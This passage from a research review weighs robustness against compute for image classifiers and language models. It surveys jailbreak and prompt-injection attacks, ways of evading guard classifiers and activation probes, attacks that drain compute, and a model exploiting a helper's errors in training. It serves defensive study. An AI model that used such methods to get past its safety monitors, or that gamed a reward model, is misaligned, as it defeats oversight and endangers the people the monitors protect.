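Fine-tuning on ordinary pictures removed nearly all the robustness. It also raised the 8-bit network's clean accuracy from 85.6% to 90.8%, so a developer who checked only clean accuracy would think the network had improved.

Thorsteinsson and colleagues also compressed an ordinary, non-robust network and then fine-tuned it on attacked pictures for three epochs. This took about 10 minutes, compared with 118 minutes for full adversarial training, and gave 57.0% robust accuracy with pruning and 60.0% with 8-bit weights. The full adversarial training lasted only 20 epochs, so a longer run might have given higher robust accuracy than either.

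All these figures come from a 20-step PGD attack. Rounding can cause gradient masking, so AutoAttack would be a better test of the 8-bit networks.

### Learning from a larger network

Distillation trains a small network, the student, to reproduce the class probabilities of a large one, the teacher. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) credits the first robust version to Goldblum and colleagues, who trained the student on pictures altered by an attack. The teacher in this version has already been adversarially trained, unlike the teacher in the defensive distillation of 2015.

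Probabilities give the student more information than a bare label does, for example that a picture of a cat looks a little like a dog. In *DARD*, Zou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report that their distilled students were more accurate, with and without an attack, than adversarially trained networks of the same design.

The student's size still limits its robustness. *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (2026) used a teacher with 46 million parameters and students of four sizes, from half that size down to 1 million. Under the most damaging attack reported, the student with 11 million parameters scored 51.8%, the one with 5 million 48.8%, and the one with 1 million 44.3%.

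A more robust teacher can produce a less robust student. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) tested teachers from RobustBench on a ResNet-18 student, using six distillation methods with each teacher. The student scored 46.46% under AutoAttack when trained with TRADES and no teacher. Some teachers raised this score by more than three points on average, and others lowered it by more than three.

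Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, offer the explanation that a small network apparently can't represent some of the robust features that a large one uses. For each of four network designs, they trained 60 robust networks with different methods and random starts, and looked for training pictures that all 60 got wrong. Out of 50,000 pictures, there were 8,979 of these for MobileNet-V2, a small network, and 1,559 for the much larger WideResNet-34-10.

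Suppose there are two classes and the teacher gives the correct one a 99% probability for one of these difficult pictures. The student's loss is lowest when the correct class's logit is higher than the other's by ln(0.99/0.01), or about 4.6. A student that can't represent the relevant feature can reach that gap only by memorising random details of the picture, which makes the student easier to attack. If the teacher gives each class 50%, the loss is lowest when the logits are equal, so the student doesn't need to memorise anything.

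Lee and Chung proved that this happens in a simplified two-layer network that they had prevented from detecting one feature, and their experiments on real pictures fit the theory. They advise choosing a teacher that gives low-confidence predictions on the pictures the student can't learn. A leaderboard's top network may therefore be a poor teacher for a small student.

### Noise and a filter in front of the network

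Another way to save computation is to move some of the work out of the network. In *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*, Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026) process each picture before it reaches the network, both in training and in use. They first add random noise with a standard deviation of about 46 brightness levels, nearly six times the attacker's budget of 8, and then smooth the picture many times with a bilateral filter.

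A bilateral filter replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. The weight falls with distance, as in ordinary blurring, but also with the difference in colour:

weight = exp(−distance² / 2s²) × exp(−difference² / 2c²)

With c = 0.05, the value used in most passes, a neighbour whose brightness differs by 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 keeps 61% of its weight, while one that differs by 0.2 keeps 0.03%. The filter therefore smooths faint patterns but leaves strong edges sharp.

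Stalder and colleagues argue that filtering a picture and adding noise to it stop different attacks. The filter pulls an altered picture back towards the original, so it fails mainly when the model misclassifies pictures very close to the original. Noise moves the picture in a random direction and fails mainly when the region of misclassified pictures is wide. An attacker can beat both only if that region is close to the original and wide.

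On an EfficientNet-B0, a small network, without adversarial training, the filter and noise together raised robust accuracy by more than the sum of their separate gains. Under an attack that averages over the randomness, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 0.2% with neither, 1.2% with the filter alone, 12.0% with noise alone and 18.9% with both. More filtering raised it to 30.8%, but the same network reached 40.3% with one-step adversarial training. The preprocessor is therefore useful mainly as an addition to adversarial training.

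The table shows that combination. Because the defence is random, the last column is the fairer test.

| Network | Generated pictures | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | AutoAttack, averaging over the randomness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | 20 million | 90.12% | 64.40% | – |
| With preprocessor | 20 million | 90.52% | 73.08% | 70.9% |
| WideResNet-82-12 | 150 million | 93.04% | 71.41% | – |
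| With preprocessor | 50 million | 90.12% | 74.32% | 73.00% |
| WideResNet-94-16 | 500 million, with repeats | 93.68% | 73.71% | – |

The last row shows the network that led RobustBench. The best preprocessed network scores 0.6 points higher than that leader under standard AutoAttack, but 0.7 points lower under the averaging attack. It also gets about 10% of unaltered pictures wrong, compared with 6% for the leader.

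The savings are still large. Stalder and colleagues put the training computation at about 35% of the leading model's. Based on their other figures, it should be only about 15%, since the network is half the size and trains for 30% as long. The smaller network also needs roughly half as much computation per picture.

The preprocessor adds almost nothing to the FLOPs. Ten filter passes take 3.6 million FLOPs, so the 100 passes that the best network uses for each picture take about 36 million, while the network takes 52 billion. But the passes have to run one after another, so the delay may be much longer than expected from the FLOPs alone.

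The preprocessor probably improves WideResNet-28-10 less than it appears to. Without it, Stalder and colleagues' network scored 64.40%, while RobustBench lists a network of the same design, also trained with 20 million generated images, at 67.73%. The researchers noticed that their networks fell short of published results but couldn't find the cause. Measured against the published network, the gain is about three points instead of six and a half.

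They also suspect that the filter causes some gradient masking. To check, they wrote an attack that leaves out the noise and follows the gradients through the filters alone. The preprocessor still helped, but its large advantage at bigger budgets disappeared. DiffPure, which also adds noise and then removes it, lost more than 20 points once other researchers attacked it properly. The new defence's filter is much simpler and easier to attack directly, so such a large fall is less likely, but 73.00% is best read as an upper limit.

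### Spending more only on hard pictures

Most pictures are easy to classify, and a system can save time by doing less computation on them. An early-exit network has extra classifiers partway through. If the first one's confidence is high enough, the network returns its answer and skips the remaining layers. Suppose the first exit comes after 20% of the computation and three quarters of pictures leave there. The average computation is then 0.75 × 20% + 0.25 × 100% = 40% of the full network's. Some companies screen language-model requests in two stages for the same reason.

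An attacker can slow the system down by making pictures hard on purpose. The attacker runs PGD with a different goal, changing the pixels to lower the confidence at every exit. The final answer can stay correct. In the example, each such picture takes 2.5 times the average computation, so a system with just enough hardware for the average load would start to fall behind. Researchers have demonstrated such attacks on early-exit image networks, and changes too small to notice removed most of the savings in computation.

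Some defences have the same weakness. PatchCleanser runs its second round of masks only when the classifier's answers for the masked copies of a picture disagree. With 36 masks, the classifier runs 36 times if all the answers agree. If 10 answers differ from the majority, the second round can add 360 runs, making the defence up to 11 times slower. PatchCleanser's guarantee covers its answer but not its running time.

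Adversarial training doesn't automatically fix this, because an early exit depends on the network's confidence as well as its accuracy. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) compared many adversarial training methods on classifiers that may decline to answer when unsure. Several methods improved robust accuracy but made the networks worse at assigning lower confidence to mistakes than to correct answers. The study didn't test early exits, but they use the same kind of threshold. An attacker could exploit poor confidence estimates to slow down the processing of easy pictures or to make the network give a wrong answer at the first exit.

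A time limit caps the delay, but it forces the system to return early answers for the hardest pictures, which most need the later layers. The safe alternative is to buy enough hardware to run every picture through the whole network. Early exits then still save electricity on ordinary days, but they no longer reduce the hardware required or the worst-case delay.

Another option is to let the operator decide how much protection to use. *FLOAT*, by Kundu, Sundaresan and colleagues, trains a single network with an adjustable setting that adds scaled noise to its weights. Moving the setting from zero to one shifts the network from favouring accuracy on unaltered pictures to favouring robustness. The setting needs no extra layers, so it doesn't noticeably slow the network. One version also lets the operator choose a narrower network. An attacker can't change the setting by altering a picture, but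 the operator has to know when an attack is likely.

### Waste or robustness?

Three of the savings come with little or no loss of robustness. A network that was too large for its training budget can shrink to a third of its size and become slightly more robust. Storing weights in 8 bits lowers robust accuracy by half a point or less when measured with PGD, though a stronger attack might find a larger loss. Halving a network that is already the right size for its training budget takes some extra training but, according to the scaling law, does not reduce robustness.

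Heavier compression reduces robustness. Even the best pruning method in the AutoAttack re-test lost four points, and a student model with 1 million parameters scored more than seven points below one with 11 million. The preprocessor lowers clean accuracy instead. Early exits lose nothing on ordinary pictures, but an attack can eliminate most of the saving in computation.

How many weights a network can lose without becoming much less robust depends on the starting network. Sehwag and colleagues removed 90% of the weights from WideResNet-28-10 and lost 0.3 points of robust accuracy, while the narrower WideResNet-28-4 lost 2.0. Most of these compression results start from networks with less than 60% robust accuracy, trained on far fewer images than today's best networks. A network sized by a scaling law and trained on hundreds of millions of images probably has fewer weights to spare, so the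 same methods may reduce its robust accuracy more.

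## Do language models face the same trade-off?

Making language models robust also takes extra computation, but often far less than for image classifiers. Making a model larger doesn't reliably protect it, and letting it reason for longer helps on some tasks but not on others. Guard classifiers, which screen a model's inputs or outputs for harmful content, now need much less computation than they did. Anthropic's classifiers added about 24% to the computation needed to run its model in 2025 and about 1% in 2026, although most of the evidence that they work comes from the company's own tests.

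### No pixel budget

Language models have no equivalent of the 8/255 limit, and people may disagree about whether an answer is harmful. A general explanation of online privacy, for example, could help a journalist or a criminal.

Some researchers therefore study tasks with a definite answer, such as telling spam from other email, and let the attacker add only a short string of tokens (words or pieces of words). Others let people attack a complete system however they like and count how often they succeed. Both groups replace the perturbation budget with the attacker's effort, which they can measure in FLOPs, attempts or hours.

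### Larger models

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) tested two model families, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion to 14 billion). They turned most of the models into classifiers with two possible answers. The tasks included detecting spam, judging whether a film review was positive, and comparing the lengths of two words. Their main attack adds ten tokens to the end of the text and uses the model's gradients to find replacements for those tokens that raise the loss, much as PGD does with pixels. The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified texts that the model gets wrong after the attack.

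Larger models resisted the attack better on some tasks. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million, and on word lengths, size seemed to make no difference.

Adversarial training was much more reliable. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked 200 more training texts, added them to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 texts drawn from both the pool and clean data. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% at every model size. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach the same robustness, but each round took so much more computation that they used more FLOPs overall.

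This still takes very little computation compared with image classifiers, for which adversarial training takes about nine times as much as ordinary training. Language-model developers spend most of their training computation on pretraining, in which the model learns from a huge collection of general text, and they can limit training against attacks to a short stage afterwards. On the spam task, a stage that used 0.001% as much computation as pretraining cut the success rate of one attack from 50% to under 10%.

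The protection also depended on where the attacker added tokens. After training against tokens added at the end of the text, the larger models resisted tokens inserted 90% of the way through, but no model reliably resisted tokens added at the beginning.

### When both sides spend more

Howe and colleagues also asked whether the attacker or the defender gains when both use more computation. They measured how much computation the attacker needed for a 2% success rate as the defender did more adversarial training. On a graph with logarithmic axes, a slope of 1 would mean that the attacker must double its computation whenever the defender does. The slope was below 1 at every model size, so an attacker who matched each doubling would succeed more often. If the slope were 0.5, for example, the attacker would need only 2^0.5, or about 1.4, times as much computation to maintain the 2% success rate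 when the defender doubled.

Larger models took more computation to attack when the same amount was used to defend them. If this trend continued, attacking a large enough model would eventually take more computation than defending it. But this comparison leaves out how often each side has to do the work. The defender trains the model once, while in these tests the attacker had to repeat the search for every text. An attack that works on many requests would take much less computation per request.

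Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, reanalysed the Pythia data in October 2026, using a method registered in advance. The analysis estimates how much computation adversarial training needs to bring the attack success rate down to 10%. On the spam task, this grows as

computation ∝ N^0.60

where N is the number of parameters. A model ten times as large therefore needs about four times as much computation to become robust. Pretraining it takes ten times as much, so robustness takes a smaller share of the total. The share fell from about 0.3% of pretraining for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. Three other tasks gave exponents between 0.35 and 0.49.

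These models had only 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The exponent is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.42 to 0.78. It may be too low because the smallest model trained for 60 rounds against attacks that grew stronger slowly, while the largest trained for 5. This difference probably made the small models seem to need more computation to protect than they do. The four smallest models shared one training schedule, but on their own they gave an exponent of 0.25 with an interval from −0.37 to 0.87, too wide to be useful.

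The attack used in training mattered more than model size. When the training attack tried only random tokens, no model reached the 10% target against the gradient-based attack, however long it trained.

### Measuring attacks in FLOPs

Most tests of language models report how often an attack succeeds within a fixed number of attempts, as if every attempt took the same amount of computing. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) counts the attacker's FLOPs instead. The table compares a gradient-based search with a much simpler attack that rewrites the request using ready-made templates. A TFLOP is a trillion FLOPs.

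| Qwen2.5 model | Gradient search, TFLOPs for 50% success | Gradient search, success within 10 steps | Templates, TFLOPs for 50% success | Templates, success within 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 20.0 | 99% | 8.2 | 99% |
| 3 billion | 173.7 | 81% | 13.4 | 98% |
| 7 billion | 399.7 | 73% | 22.8 | 94% |

Breaking the largest model with the gradient search took 20 times as much computation as breaking the smallest, but only 2.8 times as much with templates. The factor of 20 is mostly due to size, because each step of the search runs the target model more than a hundred times, and the largest model takes about 15 times as much computation to run. An attacker can avoid some of this computation by searching on a small model and reusing the resulting attack on a larger one. Attacks made for the smallest Qwen2.5 model succeeded on 15% of requests to Qwen3-8B, a newer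 and much larger model.

Further training can also make a model less robust. Ehghaghi and colleagues attacked Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, after successive stages of its training. Template attacks succeeded on 50% of requests after training on example answers, 67% after training on data about which of two answers is better, and 90% after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. All these models are small, and none of the attacks was designed for a particular defence, so a determined attacker might need less computation than these attacks used.

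### Longer reasoning

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Each token takes roughly two FLOPs per parameter, so 10,000 extra tokens from a model with 30 billion parameters take about 6 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs. The model produces tokens one after another, so the delay grows with the amount of reasoning. But reasoning also tends to improve ordinary answers, whereas adversarial training usually makes image classifiers less accurate on unaltered pictures.

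In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI tested reasoning as a defence on two of the company's early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. They let the models reason for longer, with no adversarial training for the tasks they studied. In one test, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage, where the attacker could write anything to try to get a particular wrong answer, such as 42.

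For a fixed amount of attacker effort, the attackers' success rate usually fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. The same happened in most tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model processes, such as a web page. In a few cases, the success rate rose with a little reasoning before falling with more, possibly because the model needed some computation to follow the attacker's instructions at all.

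More reasoning can help a model apply a clear rule, but it didn't help when the rules were unclear. An automated attacker that could rewrite a harmful request up to 25 times kept succeeding at every level of reasoning. It often removed the harmful purpose and asked for general information on the same subject. Zaremba and colleagues think many of the answers may not have broken the model's rules, and that the automatic judge was applying a stricter standard.

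Forty people also attacked o1-preview without knowing how much reasoning it was using. On average, they needed 11.0 attempts to get a forbidden answer at the lowest of five reasoning levels, about 16 at each of the three middle levels, and 22.6 at the highest. Doubling the number of attempts needed is a useful improvement, but it is far weaker protection than on arithmetic, where attacks had near-zero success rates.

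An attacker can also try to make the model reason less. One such prompt worked better against o1-mini than against o1-preview. An operator can at least watch for unusually short reasoning, which is a sign of this attack.

### When attackers can see the reasoning

OpenAI hid the o1 models' reasoning from users, but many open models show theirs. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, tested 12 open models with 7 billion to 32 billion parameters. They controlled the reasoning's length by cutting it off at a limit, or by adding the word "Wait" if the model was about to finish early.

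When only the final answer was judged, the results were similar to OpenAI's. As the reasoning limit rose from 100 tokens to 16,000, the model QwQ-32B ignored a larger share of planted instructions, up from about 35% to 75%. Its resistance to attempts to extract a secret from its instructions rose from about 60% to 80%. Resistance to harmful requests hardly changed.

When they judged the reasoning itself, more of it made every kind of attack more successful. A 14-billion-parameter model went from about 90% robustness against planted instructions to below 20%. Wu and colleagues explain this with a simple calculation. If each token has at least a small chance p of revealing something it shouldn't, the chance that this happens somewhere in L tokens is at least

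1 − (1 − p)^L

With p = 0.0001, this is 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000.

How much this matters depends on what the attacker wants. A secret or a dangerous instruction does harm as soon as someone can read it, even if the final answer is a refusal. But an attacker who plants instructions usually wants to change the final answer or make the model take some action, so the attack fails if the model mentions the instructions while reasoning but then ignores them.

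Hiding the reasoning is also only a partial solution. Some models can use outside tools, such as a search engine, while they reason, so a bad step can do damage before there is an answer to check. In a simulation with one open model, the share of cases with an unsafe tool call rose from 0% to about 13% as the reasoning limit rose from 100 tokens to 8,000. Participants in a public competition also extracted hidden reasoning from both o1 models, at least ten times each in under 8,000 attempts.

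### Reasoning and adversarial training together

Longer reasoning was also a weak defence against altered images. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) points out that attacks made for another system still fooled OpenAI's o1 vision model 39% of the time at the highest reasoning level shown. The paper suggests that a model can reason its way past an attack only if it can still make sense of the attacked input. Extra reasoning should therefore help most when the model is already fairly robust.

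They tested this on three versions of LLaVA, a small model that takes both pictures and text, using 200 attacked pictures. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy from 38.0% to 44.5% without adversarial training, from 56.0% to 65.5% with a little, and from 62.0% to 73.0% with a lot. This fits the hypothesis, but the smallest and largest gains differ by only nine pictures. Two much larger models with no adversarial training gained 0.5 and 5 points, so model size doesn't seem to explain the gains.

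The difference was clearer in a white-box test, where the extra computation came from repeating text in the prompt that conflicted with the attacker's goal. Five repetitions raised the average number of PGD steps needed to fool the most robust version from 25 to 63, but only from 6 to 7 for the ordinary version. When the attacker was limited to smaller changes, repetition also made the version with a little adversarial training noticeably harder to fool.

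If the hypothesis is right, computation used in training makes computation used in reasoning more useful, so the two aren't simply alternatives. McDonald and colleagues mostly tested small models and attacks on images, so this may not apply to text-only jailbreaks of the largest models.

### Guard classifiers

A developer can also add a guard classifier without changing the main model. The guard can be much smaller than the model it protects because it only has to recognise a few kinds of harmful content. But it has to run on nearly every request, and almost all requests are harmless, so the computation it uses and its false alarms both matter.

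*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's first system of this kind. It uses two fine-tuned language models, one to check the prompt and one to check the answer. Both are trained on thousands of example conversations, which another language model writes from a "constitution". This is a written list of permitted subjects, such as school chemistry, and forbidden ones, such as how to make chemical weapons.

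The second classifier gives a new score after every token because users expect to see an answer as the model writes it. If the score passes a threshold, the system stops the answer. In an automated test, the guarded model refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without the classifiers. The classifiers increased computation by 23.7% and the share of ordinary requests refused by 0.38 percentage points.

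Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to try to break an early prototype, with prizes of up to $15,000. In more than 3,000 hours, none found a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that gets detailed answers to nearly all the forbidden questions. But the prototype refused far more harmless requests than the later system, so its strong result and the later system's modest drawbacks belong to different classifiers. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that attackers did find one universal jailbreak in a later bounty programme.

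### Screening in two stages

Attackers found that they could split a harmful request into harmless-looking parts, or get the model to disguise its answer so that it looked harmless on its own. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) responded with a single classifier that checks the answer together with the prompt. In tests with human attackers, serious vulnerabilities were about half as frequent, but the new classifier took 50% more computation than the pair of classifiers it replaced.

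To reduce computation, a smaller classifier can check everything first and pass anything suspicious to a larger one, which makes the decision. A false alarm at the first stage uses some extra computation but doesn't itself cause a refusal, so the developer can set that stage to be very cautious.

If checking an exchange with the larger classifier costs 1, the smaller one costs about 1/3. About 10% of exchanges go on to the second stage, so the average cost is

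1/3 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43

This is less than half the computation needed to check everything with the larger classifier. The first stage accounts for 0.33 of the 0.43, or 77%, so reducing its computation would save the most. The full system used 5.4 times less computation than the single classifier it replaced, but more than half of that improvement came from a newer, more efficient second-stage model.

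An attacker could increase the computation required by sending many suspicious-looking requests, as with image networks that do more work on hard pictures. If every exchange went to the second stage, the average computation would be 1.33, about three times the usual amount.

### Reusing the model's own activations

The next version replaced the first-stage classifier with a probe. While a language model processes a token, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, its activations. The model needs them to produce the next token, so the guard can use them without running a second network. A linear probe is a linear classifier that uses activations instead of brightness values and converts its score into a probability:

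p = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations from all layers, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations in each, the probe needs about 377,000 FLOPs per token (2 × 46 × 4,096). A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

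Training the probe is harder than running it, because each example has only one label for the whole exchange. A harmful answer may begin with several harmless sentences, and ordinary training would teach the probe to score those as harmful. Cunningham and colleagues give each position in the text a weight proportional to exp(z), where z is the probe's score there, averaged over 16 tokens. If one position scores −2 and another 3, the second gets more than 99% of the weight. The probe can therefore rate the opening sentences as harmless with almost no penalty. In a harmless exchange, the same weighting heavily penalises a confident false alarm.

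On about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts, the probe did better than the small first-stage classifier and almost as well as the larger one, but it raised more false alarms on harmless scientific requests. The probe and the larger classifier tended to make different mistakes, so the final system combines their scores whenever the probe sends an exchange to the second stage.

The probe passes on about 5.5% of exchanges and uses almost no compute itself, so average compute use is about 0.055 on the same scale, compared with 0.43 for the two-stage version. This matches the eightfold saving that Cunningham and colleagues report.

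### How strong is the evidence?

The table compares the four systems. A serious vulnerability is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

| System | Relative computation | Serious vulnerabilities found | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and answer | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
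| One classifier for both | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in stages | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system uses much less computation than the original. Anthropic estimates that it would add about 1% to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4.0. This is consistent with the table, since 3.5% of the original 23.7% is 0.8%.

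The fall in refusals is smaller than it first appears. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% with the 2025 system to 0.05% with the new one. But when Cunningham's team retested the older design, its refusal rate was only 0.073%, so the new system refuses about a third less often than that version. The new system also refuses slightly more often than the two systems before it.

The evidence for greater robustness is weaker still, because attackers found so few vulnerabilities. They found one in 198,000 attempts on the lower-compute system. The same number of attempts would have produced about four at the oldest system's rate and about two at the two-stage system's rate, so the lower count could be partly luck. The tests are stronger evidence that the lower-compute system is about as robust as the higher-compute ones than that it is more robust.

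Anthropic designed these tests and paid the attackers. No one in its bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system or the final one, but experts outside the programme found some for the two-stage system, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The UK's AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and FAR.AI also attacked versions of the system, but Cunningham's team does not report their results separately. FAR.AI's 2026 leaderboard provides outside estimates of what it costs to break leading models. It rates each model as a whole, so it doesn't show how much protection comes from a guard classifier.

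These attackers also didn't have the model's weights, unlike the attackers in the standard image tests. Anthropic argues that a model's internal activations are much harder to manipulate than its answers. That may be true for someone who can only type prompts, but a white-box attacker could use the probe's gradients to evade it, as Carlini and Wagner did with ten image detectors in 2017. Anyone who obtained the weights could also run the model without the guard.

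### Probes at other companies

Researchers elsewhere have found similar savings. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes on Google's Gemini did better than language models used as classifiers, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Sending the least certain 8% of cases to a language model reduced errors further, although the uncertainty was large. Those cases would account for nearly all of the combined system's cost, which would be about a twelfth of the cost of using the language model on everything, but hundreds of times that of the probe alone.

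Good results on fixed test sets don't show that a probe can withstand an attack. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) describes probes for an open model with 8 billion parameters. The probes are less than 0.2% of the model's size. Their F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 99% on one benchmark but 83% and 84% on two others. Tests against attackers who adapt to the probes are still future work.

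Newer probes also cover other kinds of misuse. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) presents a probe for detecting harmful hacking in both users' requests and an AI agent's actions. It updates its score after every token, using information from earlier tokens, which could help when no single step looks harmful.

Even a probe that needs little compute can add delay, depending on how the operator connects it. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes software that offers two options. An inline probe runs before the model produces its next token, so it can stop a harmful answer in time, but the model has to wait for it. An asynchronous probe runs alongside the model and adds no delay, but the user may see harmful text before the probe finishes. An operator who chooses the inline probe can set a time limit, and must then decide whether to continue or block the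 answer if the probe exceeds it.

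## Why do imperfect and slow defences matter in safety-critical systems?

If a defence works on 74% of attacked inputs, an attacker can look for one of the other 26%, and a single success may injure someone. A slow defence is dangerous even when nobody attacks, because a car that takes longer to recognise a pedestrian also brakes later. Published attacks have worked much less often on real cars than in laboratory tests, but two hid a STOP sign from one commercial car in every run.

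### An attacker looks for the failures

Most tests of machine-learning models assume that the test inputs are independent of each other and come from the same source as the training data. Goodfellow points out that an attacker breaks the first assumption by repeatedly sending an input that works, and the second by choosing unusual inputs. An average error rate is therefore a poor guide to how often a determined attacker will succeed.

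The best CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench classifies 73.71% of attacked pictures correctly. If an attacker has five independent pictures to choose from, the chance that the network gets at least one wrong is

1 − 0.7371⁵ ≈ 78%

With ten pictures, the chance is 95%. Leaving out the pictures that the network would get wrong without an attack lowers the figure for five pictures to about 70%. Five photographs of the same object from similar angles would help the attacker less, because the attack would tend to succeed on all of them or fail on all of them.

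To keep the chance of being fooled at least once below 10%, a network would need a robust accuracy of about 98% against an attacker who tries five pictures, and 99.9% against one who tries a hundred. An attacker with a copy of the model can search in private and use only the picture that works.

A defence can also do harm by making more mistakes on ordinary inputs. If a share q of inputs are attacks, a model's overall accuracy is

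(1 − q) × clean accuracy + q × robust accuracy

Goodfellow used this to compare an undefended ImageNet model with a more robust but less accurate one from 2018. The robust model was the better choice only if at least 7.1% of inputs were attacks. The CIFAR-10 network has 93.68% clean accuracy, while the best ordinary model has 99.5%. If the ordinary model gets every attacked picture wrong, the break-even point is similar, at 7.3%.

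Few systems face attacks that often, but this calculation treats all mistakes as equally harmful. If a mistake under attack did 100 times as much damage as an ordinary one, the robust network would be worth using once about one input in 1,300 was an attack. In a car, however, missing a STOP sign is just as dangerous whether or not an attacker caused it. A defence that causes many more ordinary mistakes could therefore cause more accidents than it prevents.

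*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* considers plans in which one AI model helps to train or check another. If training rewards the main model for a high score from the helper, the main model can learn to exploit the helper's mistakes, even without a human attacker. The essay rates this risk as high for training on a learned reward model, and lower for a helper that only tests the finished model. It gives a subjective 35% chance that nobody will ever solve adversarial robustness, even by the modest standard that no one can exploit a system to cause a catastrophe.

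### Failure rates in aircraft and cars

Aviation regulators accept only much lower failure rates, but they measure something different. Under the US aviation regulator's guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (FAA, 2024), the more severe a failure is, the rarer it must be. The training company Sofema Aviation (2024) lists the numerical limits used in Europe.

| Severity | Possible result | Accepted probability per flight hour |
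|---|---|---|
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ or less |

The FAA defines these probabilities as averages over all aircraft of one type: the number of times a failure is expected to occur in the type's operating life, divided by the type's total flight hours. If 1,000 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, they fly 90 million hours. At a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the chance that the failure will ever happen to any of them is about 9%. Regulators chose 10⁻⁹ by dividing an overall limit of 10⁻⁷ among roughly 100 possible catastrophic failures.

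The road-vehicle safety standard ISO 26262 sets a target of less than one dangerous random hardware failure per 100 million hours for the most dangerous functions. This target covers faults such as a broken chip, but not attacks that fool a classifier, which can succeed even when all the hardware is working.

It would be a mistake to compare 26% with 10⁻⁹ and conclude that image classifiers are hundreds of millions of times too unreliable. The first figure is a share of attacked pictures, and the second is a rate per hour of normal operation. To convert one into the other, an engineer would need to know two more things:

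accidents per hour = attacks per hour × share that succeed × accidents per successful attack

Suppose that a car meets one attack per million hours, 26% of attacks succeed, and one success in 100 causes an accident. Attacks then cause 2.6 × 10⁻⁹ accidents per hour. If someone publishes an easy method and attacks become a thousand times more common, the rate rises to 2.6 × 10⁻⁶, even though the car hasn't changed. Engineers can't use tests of the classifier to predict how many people will decide to attack it.

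The FAA's guidance on safety analysis covers outside events such as lightning and bird strikes, but excludes sabotage and similar intentional acts. A system could therefore meet aviation's 10⁻⁹ limit and still be easy to attack.

Ordinary test sets are also too small to show such low rates. Even if a network classified all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly under attack, the result would show with 95% confidence only that its failure rate was below about 0.03% per attacked picture, and only for the kind of attack tested.

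### A tenth of a second

In *The Architectural Implications of Autonomous Driving* (2018), Lin, Zhang and colleagues proposed that a self-driving car should process its view of the traffic at least ten times a second, taking no more than 100 milliseconds each time. They argued that a car should react faster than a human driver, whose fastest possible action takes 100 to 150 milliseconds. The limit also matched figures from the companies Mobileye and Udacity.

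The limit is a design goal, and missing it slightly wouldn't necessarily make a car worse than a human. Drivers typically take 600 milliseconds to react when they expect an interruption, 850 milliseconds when they don't, and 2.2 seconds to reach full braking. But a shorter delay is always safer, and the limit has to cover the whole system, from detecting objects to planning the car's next move.

In the system that Lin and colleagues built, the tracker and the planner cannot start until the object detector finishes, so a slow detector delays both. Detection, tracking and working out the car's position each exceeded the 100-millisecond limit on a server with ordinary processors. Graphics chips reduced the system's near-worst-case delay by a factor of 169, enough to meet the limit.

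A defence could use up much of that gain. Suppose a detector takes 25 milliseconds, and a defence makes it take four times as long. The extra 75 milliseconds would leave no time for the rest of the system. At 100 km/h, a car covers 27.8 metres per second, so it would also travel

27.8 × 0.075 ≈ 2.1 metres

further before it started to brake. If the brakes slow the car by 8 metres per second every second, stopping from 100 km/h takes about 48 metres. A car that would otherwise have stopped just short of a pedestrian would then hit them at about 21 km/h.

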